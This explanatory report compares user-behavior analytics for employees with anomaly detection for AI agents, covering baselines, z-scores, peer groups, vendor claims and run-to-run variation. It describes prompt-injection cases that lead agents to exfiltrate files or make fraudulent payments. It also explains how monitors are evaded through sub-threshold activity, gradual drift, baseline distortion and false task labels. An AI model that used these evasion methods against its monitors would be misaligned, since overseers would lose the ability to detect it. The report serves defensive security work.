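# Behavioral anomaly detection for AI agents compared with user-behavior analytics for employees

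## How behavior analytics for employees works

User and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) is security software that learns the normal activity of each person or machine account in an organization and scores departures from it. Companies use it mainly to find insiders, meaning anyone or anything that can misuse legitimate access, such as a sales manager who copies the customer list before joining a competitor, or a criminal who logs in with that manager's stolen password. Companies now give AI agents similar access, which raises the question of whether a method built to detect employees acting out of character can also detect agents doing so.

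An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions with software tools. Each action, such as reading a file or querying a database, is a tool call. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, and the trace is the recorded sequence of steps in that run. An agent reconciling a month's invoices might list a folder, open thirty files, query the payments database once and write a summary, which makes a trace with 33 tool calls. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, calls a run a "trial" and a trace also a "transcript". It notes that a model's outputs vary between runs, so repeating a request may produce a different trace.

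User and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) predates the AI agents discussed in this report. The research firm Gartner defined user behavior analytics as a product category in 2014 and added "entity" in 2015, according to *User Behavior Analytics (UBA/UEBA)* (Warner, 2019). Entities include servers, applications and data stores, so the idea of profiling something other than a person is about a decade old. Vendors applied it unevenly, however. Gartner's *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics* (Sadowski, Litan et al., 2018) found that vendors who specialized in detecting malicious employees monitored only staff and trusted outsiders, leaving out the accounts that programs use. Vendors who looked for stolen accounts monitored more broadly.

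### From logs to a baseline

Behavior analytics starts with logs, the records that computer systems keep of what each account did and when. Microsoft lists several sources for its Sentinel product, including sign-ins, changes to roles and groups in the company directory, activity in cloud storage, and Windows events such as a failed logon or the start of a new program. Some products also use personnel records; IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* mentions employees who have given notice or might be disgruntled. Ordinary logs contain almost no information about motive. Sadowski and colleagues thought that intent was difficult to assess, and that the best products for catching malicious employees therefore also used email, performance reviews and social media.

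Next, the software has to work out who did what. Logs record accounts, and one employee may have several, such as an email login, a database user name and an administrator account. IBM's *What is user behavior analytics (UBA)?* explains that many products merge these into a single identity, so that patterns spread over several applications become visible. Microsoft's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* notes that merging fails if an alert includes a user name without its domain, because the software cannot match it to the person's other records and creates a second entity.

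Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Exabeam, a UEBA vendor, describes an attack in which one machine uses several user names within a short time. This spreads the suspicious activity across several users' sessions, so no single user's risk score is high enough to stand out. Exabeam therefore also scores the machine, based on all its activity over 24 hours.

Once events are sorted by identity, the software can build a baseline, a statistical description of past activity that defines what is normal. The period it covers depends on what the software is checking. Microsoft's Sentinel uses 180 days of history to decide whether a user has performed an action or opened a resource for the first time, 90 days for the country of a sign-in, 30 days for a web browser, and 10 days to decide whether an action is uncommon for that user. Long periods suit rare events, since a quarterly task would look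 new to software with one month of logs. A shorter period reflects current habits more closely.

Sadowski and colleagues reported that some vendors needed at least 30 days of data, and sometimes 90, to establish a baseline. Gartner's clients needed three to six months to get a whole project running and tuned. Stored logs shorten the wait because the software can compute a baseline from them immediately, but only if someone was already doing the job when the logs were recorded.

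### Novelty, volume and peers

Behavior analytics relies mainly on two kinds of departure from an account's usual behavior. One is novelty, when an account does something it has never done before. Sumo Logic's *Write a First Seen Rule*, part of the manual for a current security product, describes a simple test for this. For example, the software lists every country from which an employee has logged in over the last 90 days. It raises no signals during the first seven days of data. From the eighth day on, it raises a signal at any login from a country not on the list. The new country then joins the baseline, so a second login from there raises no signal.

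In *First-time Access to an Asset* (2017), Lin, then chief data scientist at Exabeam, called it an open secret among practitioners that alerts on first-time access produce many false positives. People access new assets for ordinary reasons, such as joining a project. When an IT department replaces a database server, everyone who used the old one opens the new one for the first time.

The other kind is volume, where the action is familiar and only the amount is odd. Here the software needs an average and a measure of how much the days differ. Suppose an employee in a claims department reads 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 12. The standard deviation describes the usual scatter around the average, so days of 30 or 50 files are unremarkable for this employee. The software then expresses any new day as a z-score, its distance from the mean counted in standard deviations:

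z = (files read that day − mean) / standard deviation

On a day with 400 reads, z = (400 − 40) / 12 = 30. This is an anomaly score, which measures how far an observed activity lies from its baseline. If the company sets its alert threshold at three standard deviations above the baseline, the threshold is 40 + 3 × 12 = 76 reads, far below that day's 400.

Sumo Logic's *Write an Outlier Rule* uses the same arithmetic and lets the customer set the threshold anywhere from one to five standard deviations, or 52 to 100 files for the claims employee. Its example rule for failed logins uses three standard deviations and adds a minimum count of 10. The minimum helps because someone who almost never mistypes a password has a mean near zero and very little scatter, so three typos in one morning could produce an enormous z-score.

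A patient thief can also evade a volume rule. In the example, an employee who reads 75 files a day stays just under the alert threshold while reading 35 more than usual. Within eleven working days, the employee has read more extra files than on the single 400-file day, and this rule has raised no alert.

A large anomaly can also distort the baseline used to detect it. Suppose the software keeps the 400-file day in a 90-day baseline with 89 ordinary days. The mean rises only from 40 to 44, but the standard deviation jumps from 12 to nearly 40, which moves the alert line from 76 files to about 163. Until that day drops out of the window, the employee could read 150 files daily without triggering an alert. Products can guard against this by excluding flagged days, but they then adapt more slowly when the employee's job has changed.

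Most products compare an employee with other people as well as with the employee's own past. A peer group is the set of accounts or runs that one account or run is compared with. For employees, it usually means colleagues who do similar work. By 2015, Gartner was advising buyers to favor products that profile peer groups, according to a passage quoted in a press release from Varonis (2015), one of the vendors. IBM gives the example of a marketing employee who starts pulling customers' credit card records. Nobody else in marketing does that, so the access is suspicious even if the employee is too new to have much history. The comparison can also clear someone. If the rest of the claims department reads 400 files on the same day, an audit is a more likely explanation than theft.

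Finding the right peers is hard because an employee belongs to a department, an office, a job grade and several mailing lists. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* describes ranking peers by shared security groups and mailing lists, with small groups counting for more. That weighting seems right because two people on a list of six probably work together, while sharing the all-staff list is no evidence that they do. Sentinel stores the 20 closest peers for each user.

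Lin describes a more ambitious use of colleagues' behavior, based on the method that shops use to recommend films. For example, a table might have a row for each of 10,000 employees and a column for each of 40,000 servers, devices and applications, with each cell counting how often that person used that asset. Nearly all the cells are zero. An algorithm uses the patterns in the rest to predict how often each employee would use an asset they have never touched. If Alice opens a server for the first time and the algorithm would have predicted frequent use, the software can lower the alert's risk or drop the alert. Lin reports that this cut first-access alerts by as much as 30 to 50 percent in various real networks. The figure comes from the company selling the product, and even if it is accurate, at least half of the alerts remain.

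### From weak signals to an alert

Each of these tests provides only weak evidence on its own, and security teams would soon switch off a product that alerted them to every anomaly. UEBA software therefore adds each anomaly to the person's risk score and alerts the team only when the total passes a threshold.

*A User and Entity Behavior Analytics Scoring System Explained* (Lin, 2017) describes a system with more than a few hundred indicators, each of which checks for one thing. Specialists give each indicator an initial score based on experience, and the software adds up the scores of all the indicators that fire in a session. Some indicators fire constantly in a particular company and raise everyone's total, so the software learns how often each indicator has fired before and gives the frequent ones less weight. Lin first tried a single machine-learning model fed with all the data, but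 judged that it had little chance in production. It needed retraining whenever a company connected a new source of logs, and its results were hard to explain to the people who had to act on them.

In Sumo Logic's version, whoever writes a rule gives its signals a severity from 1 to 10, and by default the software opens a case for investigation when one person's combined severity exceeds 12. If, in the same week, the claims employee logs in from an unfamiliar laptop (severity 3), opens a database for the first time (4) and reads 400 files in a day (6), the total is 13 and the software opens a case. Any two of these signals would total at most 10, which is too low to open one.

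Risk scores also have to decay, or old incidents would keep adding up over a long career. Palo Alto Networks' *User Risk Scoring* describes a scale from 5 to 100 on which an incident's influence falls by about half every 30 days. An incident with a weight of 40 today has a weight of about 20 in a month and about 10 in two months, and with no new incidents the score returns to 5. As a result, someone who spaces small violations several months apart never builds up a high score. Administrators can also put people on a watchlist, such as employees who are about to leave, which multiplies the effect of their incidents on the score.

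An alert gives the security team a reason to investigate but does not establish wrongdoing. Sadowski and colleagues note that software that has learned only what is normal can detect abnormal behavior but cannot determine whether it is good or bad, so an analyst has to make that judgment. The claims employee with a z-score of 30 may be stealing files, preparing for an audit or handing over cases before parental leave, and the score would be the same in each case. IBM gives the example of a user who moves a large amount of sensitive data from one cloud to another as part of a planned migration. The transfer is approved, but it triggers an alert because it is rare and very large. To resolve such a case, the analyst needs information from outside the baseline, such as a project plan or an explanation from the employee's manager.

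### What the method assumes about people

The machinery rests on some facts about employees so ordinary that vendors seldom spell them out.

- An employee has one stable identity. Baselines, peer groups and risk scores all attach to it, and they lose their value when one person's acts scatter over several names or several people share one.
- Employees keep fairly regular hours. A login at three in the morning is informative because the person is normally asleep; IBM uses nights and weekends as its standard case of a possible stolen account.
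- Their roles change slowly. Ninety days of logs describe tomorrow's work only if tomorrow's work resembles it. A promotion or a new project breaks the match for a while, and then the baseline catches up.
- Their speed has limits. Someone who opens and reads documents by hand gets through dozens in a day, which is why 400 stands out so sharply.
- They leave a long history. Sumo Logic asks for seven days of data before its rules will fire at all, and Microsoft's longest comparisons use half a year.
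- Misuse departs from habit. The employee does honest work for months, or an intruder takes over the honest employee's account, and the change shows.

The last assumption matters most, because a system that satisfied only the other five would describe normal work accurately but detect nothing. It can fail even for people. Sadowski and colleagues point out that a user or a whole peer group may be bad from the day profiling begins, which makes bad behavior the baseline. An employee who has looked up ten celebrities' medical records every week since being hired will never look different from last month. Suspicious behavior can also become part of the baseline later. IBM describes a vendor that repeatedly simulates the same data breach in sales demonstrations. The vendor's own detection tool may eventually treat the breach as normal and stop raising alerts.

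The assumptions about regularity are also doubtful for some employees. In 2018 Sadowski and colleagues considered profiling and machine learning insufficiently proven for system administrators, software developers and knowledgeable insiders. Administrators and developers can have broad access and work very irregularly, with tasks that change from day to day. The analysts advised companies to rely partly on rules they write themselves, such as one that bars an account from ever exporting a particular database, regardless of the account's past behavior. How well anomaly scoring works on employees in general is an empirical question, and whether AI agents fit the assumptions any better than developers do is disputed.

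## The case for extending behavior analytics to AI agents

Several companies that sell behavior analytics for employees, including Exabeam, Securonix and Splunk, argue that the method also works on AI agents once the software has the right data. Amazon gives similar advice to Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers who run agents. The argument starts with the access an agent needs to do its job. An agent that reconciles invoices, for example, needs an account that can open the invoice folder and query the payments database. If an attacker tricks the agent into copying the whole database, every login is genuine and every permission check succeeds, just as they would for an employee stealing from a folder she uses every day.

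### Valid credentials and unexpected behavior

Simon Hunt, chief product officer at Securonix, makes this case for the company in *AEBA*. He points out that access controls determine whether an account may do something, but are much less useful for judging whether the action makes sense. He imagines an agent that normally reads a few internal documents and writes summaries for one team. If it suddenly retrieves far more data than usual and opens unfamiliar repositories, it may still be acting within its permissions. Only a comparison with its earlier behavior would reveal the change.

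Kumar Sharad makes a similar argument for Splunk in *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*. A security team can find out which account took an action and whether it had permission, but, he writes, "neither tells us whether it was expected." He concludes that agents are "a new entity type, not a new paradigm." Steve Wilson, Exabeam's chief AI and product officer, had described agents similarly in a 2025 Computer Weekly interview titled *Exabeam*. His company already profiled users and devices, and he called agents a third class, "non-human intelligent entities."

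Wilson's main worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, an attacker emails an employee whose Microsoft Copilot assistant can read mail and open files. The email contains hidden instructions to compress the employee's files and send them to the attacker. The assistant already has access to the files and the mailbox, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password. An agent can also go wrong because of a stolen access key, a malicious change to its settings or a badly worded request. The vendors hope that all of these problems show up as a change in what the agent does, so the software can detect them without anyone specifying the cause in advance.

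Abnormal AI's *When the Agent Does Exactly What You Asked* (2026) argues that a company can only prohibit actions someone has thought of, while agents are useful partly because they find routes nobody planned. Software that compares an agent's behavior with a baseline doesn't need a list of forbidden actions, so it can flag an agent for opening a system it has never touched, even if nobody foresaw this. But the software still has to measure the aspect of behavior that changes. A test that checks only the number of emails and their recipients would miss an agent that sends the usual number of emails to the usual people with the wrong attachment.

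Nik Earnest (2026), writing for another vendor, OpenText, makes the same argument about valid credentials in *When AI agents go rogue*. He describes demonstrations in which prompt injection made agents leak company data, and says the activity was indistinguishable from normal use to an analyst reading the logs. This example shows why permission checks fail, but it also suggests that a baseline built from the same logs might have missed the leak.

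Many security chiefs already accept the comparison with insiders. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) describes a survey of 600 security chiefs by Trellix, also a security vendor, in which 78 percent included AI agents and other machine identities in their definition of insider risk. On average, respondents attributed 28 percent of their insider incidents to AI or autonomous systems and 29 percent to deliberate abuse by employees and trusted users.

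Wilson also had a practical reason for preferring behavior analytics to having one AI check another. Counting tool calls in a log is much cheaper than having a second AI check every prompt, which he thought might double the cost of a system and add several seconds of delay.

### Comparing an agent with itself

An agent would trigger many alerts in software tuned to employees because it may work at three in the morning or contact dozens of services within seconds. In *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, a proposed format for exchanging data about agents, Raza Sharif (2026) puts their event rates at roughly 10 to 1,000 times those of human users. Sharad warns that judging agents by human standards could produce many false positives, while treating them as ordinary automation could hide real anomalies.

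Vendors propose comparing each agent with its own past behavior. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by one of Exabeam's security executives, argues that a company should ask whether behavior is unusual for that specific agent. The calculation is the same as for employees. If an agent reads an average of 4,000 files a day with a standard deviation of 150, a threshold of three standard deviations is 4,450 files, and a day with 9,000 has a z-score of about 33. The software can therefore detect an unusual day even though the agent reads 100 times as many files as the claims employee, who averages 40. But this method relies on the agent's days resembling one another, and critics doubt that they do when its tasks keep changing.

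### Why agents might be easier to profile

The vendors' examples usually involve agents with narrow jobs. In the TechRadar piece, a finance agent that opens the accounting system is doing its work, but the same agent may pose a different level of risk if it opens software-development or personnel systems. A first visit to the personnel system is a stronger warning sign from a finance agent than from a finance employee, because the employee might be booking a holiday and the agent has no such personal reason to be there.

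Companies can also record every change they make to an agent. Sharif's proposal requires a signed record whenever someone deploys new code, updates a component or changes the underlying model. If the agent's behavior shifts abruptly after a recorded change, that change is a likely explanation, while an abrupt shift with no such record should trigger an alert. Employees change projects, managers and habits without leaving a comparable record in the logs.

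Agents have other advantages for behavior analytics, which vendors mention but don't use to argue that agents are easier to profile than people. One is that their logs can be more complete. An employee can photograph a screen or remember a customer's phone number, and no log will show it. An agent affects other systems only through tool calls, so the software that carries out those calls can record all of them. Many companies have not yet set up this logging, and Sharad says the challenge is to give the detection software visibility into the agent before worrying about how to model it.

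Another advantage is that a company can run many copies of the same agent. Software has to infer who an employee's peers are, but the company knows which agents have the same model, instructions and tools. If 200 copies of the invoice agent each do 20 runs a day, they produce 4,000 comparable runs daily. A copy that behaves differently from the other 199 should then stand out, but a fault that all the copies share would not. Sharif has a similar idea, defining a peer group as agents with a common purpose, deployment, framework or role.

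A company could also build the baseline before the agent starts work. It could run the invoice agent on a thousand old invoices in a test environment and record the traces, so that it has a standard of normal on the first day. A company can't ask a new employee to practice for three months before getting a password. Exabeam has moved partly in this direction with a product that helps companies check an agent's security and governance before deployment, as reported in SecurityInfoWatch's *Exabeam Introduces Agent Behavior Verification to Strengthen AI Agent Security Before Deployment* (2026), though this is closer to an inspection than to collecting a baseline. A baseline from testing would be only as good as the match between the test invoices and the real ones.

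### Exabeam's three kinds of agent

Exabeam introduced analytics for agents in September 2025, starting with data from what is now Google's Gemini Enterprise, according to Help Net Security's *Exabeam helps teams assess their security posture around AI usage* (2026). In April 2026 it extended this to agents that customers build with Google's development kit. Exabeam's white paper *Agent Behavior Analytics* divides agents into three tiers: chatbots, semi-autonomous agents and digital workers. The software learns very different things about each tier.

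For chatbots such as ChatGPT, the software mostly profiles the person typing, so this is still employee behavior analytics with a new source of logs. It learns how many prompts an employee usually sends, how much text the model processes for them and which of the chatbot's tools they use. If a criminal steals an employee's ChatGPT login and starts asking the chatbot about internal documents she has uploaded, the number of prompts jumps, the login comes from an unfamiliar place, and the chatbot's safety filters may record repeated violations.

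Semi-autonomous agents, such as the programming tool Claude Code, carry out tasks across several company systems. Exabeam wants to profile how these agents work, including which tools they call, in what order and with which credentials. This is difficult because one agent often has several credentials. It may appear in a code repository's log as "API_KEY_12345", in a database log as "svc-agent-bot" and in the email system under a third name. The detection software treats these as three separate entities. Merging one employee's accounts raises the same problem, but Exabeam says that linking an agent's credentials is still a subject of research and development.

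Exabeam's example of an agent that reviews code illustrates the limits of the current software. An attacker steals the agent's credentials and uses them to approve changes that contain a back door. The software can currently look for a spike in activity or the first use of a tool on one of the agent's accounts. Exabeam hopes eventually to flag an approval that the agent gave without first analyzing the code. That would be a much better signal, because a careful attacker can keep the number of approvals normal but would have to imitate the whole review to get the steps in the right order.

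Digital workers, such as the programming agent Devin, have their own accounts in the company directory, like employees. Exabeam applies all its existing employee rules to them unchanged. Most baselines take roughly 14 days to form, although some rules need 7 or 28 days and others work immediately. In Exabeam's example, a malicious insider reconfigures an agent that processes support tickets so that it sends customer data outside the company. The agent then queries the database more often, reads sensitive fields it had never used before and transfers data to an unusual destination. As with employees, the software combines these signals into a single case.

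Exabeam describes its coverage of digital workers as complete and advises companies to give agents formal user accounts wherever they can. It is therefore most confident about the agents that most resemble employees, but many agents don't resemble them. Some exist for only a few hours to do one job, so they never reach the 14 days needed for a mature baseline, and the rules that depend on one never apply to them. Exabeam acknowledges that any method based on an entity's history has this gap. Pooling the history of all copies of an agent could narrow it, because the pooled history would remain after any single run ended.

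### Amazon's guidance

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* is more concrete about what to measure. It warns that generic thresholds cause false alarms or missed detections because different agents have very different patterns. For a support agent, a company might track outgoing email and retrievals across different customers' records. For a programming agent, it might count code changes and commands. For a data analysis agent, it might count database queries and track how often they combine tables.

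AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for the first baseline and then updating it continually, because a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually make every day look anomalous. It recommends a rolling window of a week for an agent that developers are still changing and a month or longer for a stable one.

A short baseline also makes gradual changes harder to detect. Suppose a compromised support agent normally sends 100 emails a day and increases the number by 3 percent daily. Each day's total is only about 12 percent above the average of the previous week, which may be too little to trigger an alert. After 60 days the agent is sending almost 590 emails a day. That is about 2.7 times the average over the previous 90 days, so a longer baseline would give the company a better chance of noticing.

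The guidance's most ambitious recommendations cover what should happen after an alert. When an anomaly is severe enough, software should save a copy of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations for investigators. It should then block all the agent's permissions and notify other systems that depend on it, so they can switch to a safe alternative. Amazon wants this to take minutes and recommends that more than one person authorize the agent's return. Stopping the program without revoking its credentials would let someone restart it with the same access, and revoking them before saving its memory could destroy evidence.

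Automatic containment is easier to justify for an agent than for an employee, who would lose a day's work and might reasonably feel accused. Agents also do damage faster. But a legitimate change in an agent's work can trigger the same response as an attack, and Hunt says security teams need enough context to tell the two apart before taking consequential action. He wants human approval to remain available when the stakes warrant it. Amazon is concerned that an agent may keep running for hours while it waits for that approval.

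### A proposed common format

Products from different vendors need comparable records to follow an agent across several companies' systems. Sharif's April 2026 proposal is meant to provide them. It is an internet draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif submitted the draft as an individual, and it has no formal standing at the IETF. Its expiry date is 17 October 2026. Securonix uses the same initials, AEBA, for its own term, "Agent and Entity Behavior Analytics".

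In the draft, each action by an agent produces a small signed record. The record of a payment, for example, identifies the agent and the system it runs on, and gives the time, tool, amount and outcome. Each record also has a sequence number and a digital fingerprint of the previous record, so deleting one leaves a gap in the numbering and breaks the chain of fingerprints.

The software that analyzes these records keeps two baselines, one for the last 24 hours and one for the last 90 days. Both cover measures such as how often the agent acts, which tools it uses, what a task costs and how concentrated its payments are among recipients. A significant divergence between the baselines is itself grounds for an alert. Sharif uses this check to defend against an attacker who shifts behavior gradually.

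Each new action gets an anomaly score from 0, for behavior identical to the baseline, to 1, for the largest deviation seen while the baseline was forming. The score combines the rate of activity, the type of action, the choice of tool and the agreement with the agent's peers. The draft lets developers choose the weights, so two products could give the same payment quite different scores. The upper limit is also a weakness, because an action far more extreme than anything in the baseline can score no higher than the largest deviation already in it.

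Sharif illustrates the method with a hypothetical shopping agent. It makes 95 percent of its payments through the payment company Stripe, typically for around $40, and performs about eight actions a minute. A prompt injection then makes it attempt $5,000 payments to a new recipient through a different service. Within 30 seconds it has performed 15 actions, all of them in the payment category, which normally accounts for 40 percent of its activity. The software raises a high-severity alert and recommends suspending the agent, but by then the attempted payments could total up to $75,000.

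This case is easy to detect because the amount, speed, recipient and payment service all change together. If an attacker kept to $45 payments through Stripe at the usual pace, the new recipient would be almost the only clue, and a shopping agent regularly pays new recipients. Sharif notes that the method cannot detect an agent whose malicious behavior always stays within its baseline. He also recommends checking software components and models before deployment.

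### Adoption and evidence

Companies plan to invest in monitoring AI agents, though many still struggle to do it. Abnormal AI surveyed 525 cybersecurity professionals at organizations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining 'normal' agent behavior*. Anamarija Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* that 43 percent said their organizations would invest most in behavioral monitoring of AI agents over the next two years. The next most common answer, connections between applications, got 14 percent, according to Abnormal AI.

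About half the respondents said their organizations maintained baselines for agents, compared with 76 percent for employees' sign-ins. When asked how effectively they could establish and maintain a baseline for agents, 46 percent said not at all, about two in five said very or extremely, and few gave an answer in between. This split may be because many of the 46 percent have no agent baselines, in which case the answers reflect which organizations have started using them rather than how well the method works.

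The respondents' confidence also seems inconsistent with their coverage. About 72 percent said they were better prepared to detect unusual behavior from non-human identities than from people, though non-human identities include ordinary service accounts as well as agents. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that current tools focus more on human behavior and that many organizations lack a good inventory of the agents they run. Without that inventory, a company may not know about some of its agents and so cannot build baselines for them.

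Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in these results. It announced a product for monitoring agents in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI brings governance, cloud security, and threat investigation into one suite* (2026). Exabeam, Securonix and Splunk also sell the analytics they recommend, and Amazon's guidance directs readers to Amazon's own monitoring services. These interests don't make the argument from valid credentials wrong, but they make independent measurements more important.

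A buyer would need to know a detector's recall, which is the share of harmful activity it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless activity it flags. The vendors make their case without either number. Exabeam's white paper relies on attack scenarios, and Splunk's example is a training session in which its software catches a simulated attack. For a newer release, Exabeam reports that its AI assistant sorted an average case in about 10 minutes, compared with five hours for a human analyst (Help Net Security, *Exabeam brings AI-assisted security investigations to data that must stay on-premises*, 2026). This measures how quickly a team can deal with an alert once it has one. Amazon's recommended quarterly tests likewise cover whether a company can isolate an agent and preserve the evidence, and a company could pass them with a detector that misses most attacks.

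## The case that agents have no stable baseline

Comparing an agent with its own past is useful only if that past resembles what the agent will legitimately do next. The objection to extending the method to agents is that many of them lack a lasting identity, regular habits and a long history. Vendors concede part of this objection. Writing in TechRadar, Exabeam's security executive expects agents' baselines to differ fundamentally from people's and to be changeable at any time.

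### Short-lived agents and borrowed accounts

Agents that last only a few hours, which Exabeam's baselines miss, can also be hard to identify. Pogorelec reports a software company security chief's example of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it, especially if another process started the agent several layers down.

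Ben Hirschberg, co-founder of the security vendor ARMO, describes a related problem with Kubernetes, software that runs programs in small units called pods and constantly replaces them. In *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection* (Hirschberg, 2026), he notes that a busy system may replace a pod within minutes or a few hours, while a baseline takes hours or days to form, so software that starts a new baseline for every pod spends most of its time learning. He proposes a form of pooled history that attaches the baseline to the deployment, the lasting configuration from which Kubernetes creates the pods. This works for a new copy of an invoice agent that has already run many times, but not for a new agent that someone builds and deletes on the same day.

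Many agents also have no account of their own. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved agents on company laptops, points out that such agents act with all the privileges of the person who runs them. The logs then combine two different patterns under one name. Suppose the claims employee who reads 40 files a day starts using an assistant that reads an average of 900 more under the same account, with a standard deviation of 200. The account now averages 940 files a day, and its standard deviation is also about 200. If the employee reads 400 files one day and the assistant reads its usual 900, the total is 1,300 and the z-score is 1.8, compared with 30 for the same act before the assistant arrived.

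Giving the assistant its own account would solve this problem, which is one reason Exabeam recommends it. But by definition, nobody has set up an account for an unapproved agent.

### Odd hours and bursts of work

Time of day reveals little about an agent that starts whenever someone sends it a request. This objection to baselines is weaker for scheduled agents. An invoice agent that starts at two every morning has a more regular schedule than employees do, so a run at noon would be a useful warning sign.

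Volume is harder to interpret because agents work in bursts. Hirschberg notes that one complex request can cause a jump in processor use that would trigger an alert on an ordinary program. Longer jobs also vary more. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that across repeated runs of programming tasks, the spread of costs in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost. If a one-dollar task typically varies by 30 cents, a ten-dollar task would vary by about three dollars.

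Detection software can correct for this by comparing ratios instead of differences. A run that costs twice the usual amount then gets the same score whether the task is cheap or expensive. However, calculating the ratio still requires a figure for the usual cost of that task.

### Different paths through the same task

An agent can also behave differently when its task has not changed. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. A small difference in the first search query can produce different results and lead the agent to use different tools.

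Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured this directly. He gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model, for 1,140 traces in total. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. To compare two runs, he counted how many tool names one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other:

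similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer sequence)

A run that searches the inbox, looks up a contact and sends an email is one edit away from a run that skips the lookup, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The average similarity across all tasks and models was 0.87. Ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 distinct sequences, depending on the model.

The agents' behavior was less chaotic than the objection suggests, though the tasks were short, averaging only two or three tool calls. Yagubyan also compared the arguments, the values an agent supplies to a tool, such as a search phrase or the text of an email. These varied more, with an average overlap of 0.69. The overlap had no significant relationship with whether the agent completed the task correctly, and much of the variation was probably harmless rewording.

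The arguments passed to a tool matter for security because an agent that emails a customer list to a thief may call the same tools in the same order as one that emails it to the sales director. A detector could compare only the recipient and ignore the wording of the message, but someone has to decide which arguments to compare for each tool.

Longer tasks leave more room for variation. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models on programming problems. The standard deviation of the number of steps ranged from 18 percent of the mean for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 69 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. With an alert threshold three standard deviations above the mean, a Claude run would trigger an alert at about 1.5 times the average length, while a Llama run could be three times the average length without triggering one.

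The amount of text an agent processes, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words), also varies between runs of the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models each attempted 500 programming problems four times. The highest token count for a problem was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026), one agent attempted each task ten times, and the highest count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. On one task, runs with the same instructions and code ranged from 1.4 million to 10.6 million tokens.

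Companies can often reduce the randomness by setting a model's "temperature" to zero, which makes the software pick the most likely text at every step. In Mehta's small test of this setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took essentially one path per question, but Llama still averaged 2.3 paths in five runs. Newer models may also be steadier. *EvoWeb* (2026), a test in which agents build and modify web applications, found that Claude Fable 5's overall grade varied by only 0.004 between repeated evaluations, compared with about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. However, these grades measure results, and an agent can reach the same result by different paths.

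A baseline can be useful even when an agent's behavior varies randomly. A standard deviation measures that variation, and if the pattern stays the same, observing more runs makes the estimate more accurate. However, the variation widens the range of behavior that counts as normal, which makes an attacker harder to detect.

### How a mix of tasks widens the baseline

A greater difficulty is that one agent may do very different jobs. Suppose 90 percent of an agent's runs are task A, a quick lookup that averages 5 tool calls with a standard deviation of 2. The other 10 percent are task B, a long review that averages 200 calls with a standard deviation of 20. A baseline that pools the two tasks predicts the number of calls in a run poorly, even though each task is quite predictable on its own.

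The law of total variance explains why. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. If X is the number of calls and T is the task, then:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | T)] + Var(E[X | T])

The first term is the average variance within each task, and the second is the variance between the tasks' means. For this agent, the pooled mean is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 200 = 24.5 calls. The calculation then goes as follows:

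- Within tasks: 0.9 × 2² + 0.1 × 20² = 43.6
- Between tasks: 0.9 × (5 − 24.5)² + 0.1 × (200 − 24.5)² = 3,422
- Total: about 3,466, which gives a standard deviation of about 59

Almost 99 percent of the variance comes from the difference between the tasks. An alert threshold three standard deviations above the pooled mean is about 201 calls, so nearly half of ordinary task B runs trigger an alert. An attacker who hijacks a lookup (task A) and makes 100 calls gets a z-score of (100 − 24.5) / 59, or about 1.3. Against a baseline for task A alone, the same run would score (100 − 5) / 2, or 47.5.

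The threshold also moves when the mix of work changes. If B falls to 5 percent of runs, the threshold drops to about 143 calls and almost every B run triggers an alert. If B rises to 20 percent, the threshold climbs to about 280 and almost none do. When the variation within each task is small, a long task that makes up a share p of the runs has an average z-score of about √((1 − p) / p), which is 3 when p is 10 percent. The pooled score therefore mostly measures how rare the task is, so a quarterly audit would score as a serious anomaly no matter how well the agent behaved.

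### A separate baseline for each task

One remedy is to compare each run only with others that have the same task, role or declared purpose. This removes the variance between tasks and can work well for narrow agents.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested a detailed version on two agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that handles company purchasing. The software learns from normal traces which tools must come before others and which can come in any order. For example, a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress may need both orthopedics and psychiatry, which the agent can consult in either order. The software then checks whether the actions make sense together, so it would flag a run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even if that sequence of tools had appeared before.

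The software had F1 scores of 0.93 for the clinic and 0.96 for purchasing, out of a possible 1. F1 combines recall with the share of alerts that are correct. But Liu and colleagues built the test data themselves, and almost a fifth of the traces were abnormal, a much larger share than a company would normally expect.

The remedy also depends on a reliable task label. If a company's scheduler starts an invoice run, it can attach the label before the agent reads anything. A label the agent supplies itself is much less trustworthy, because a prompt injection that changes the agent's behavior can also change its declared purpose. In the example, a hijacked lookup with 180 calls has a z-score of 87.5 against task A, but if the agent labels the run as task B, the score is −1 and the run looks ordinary.

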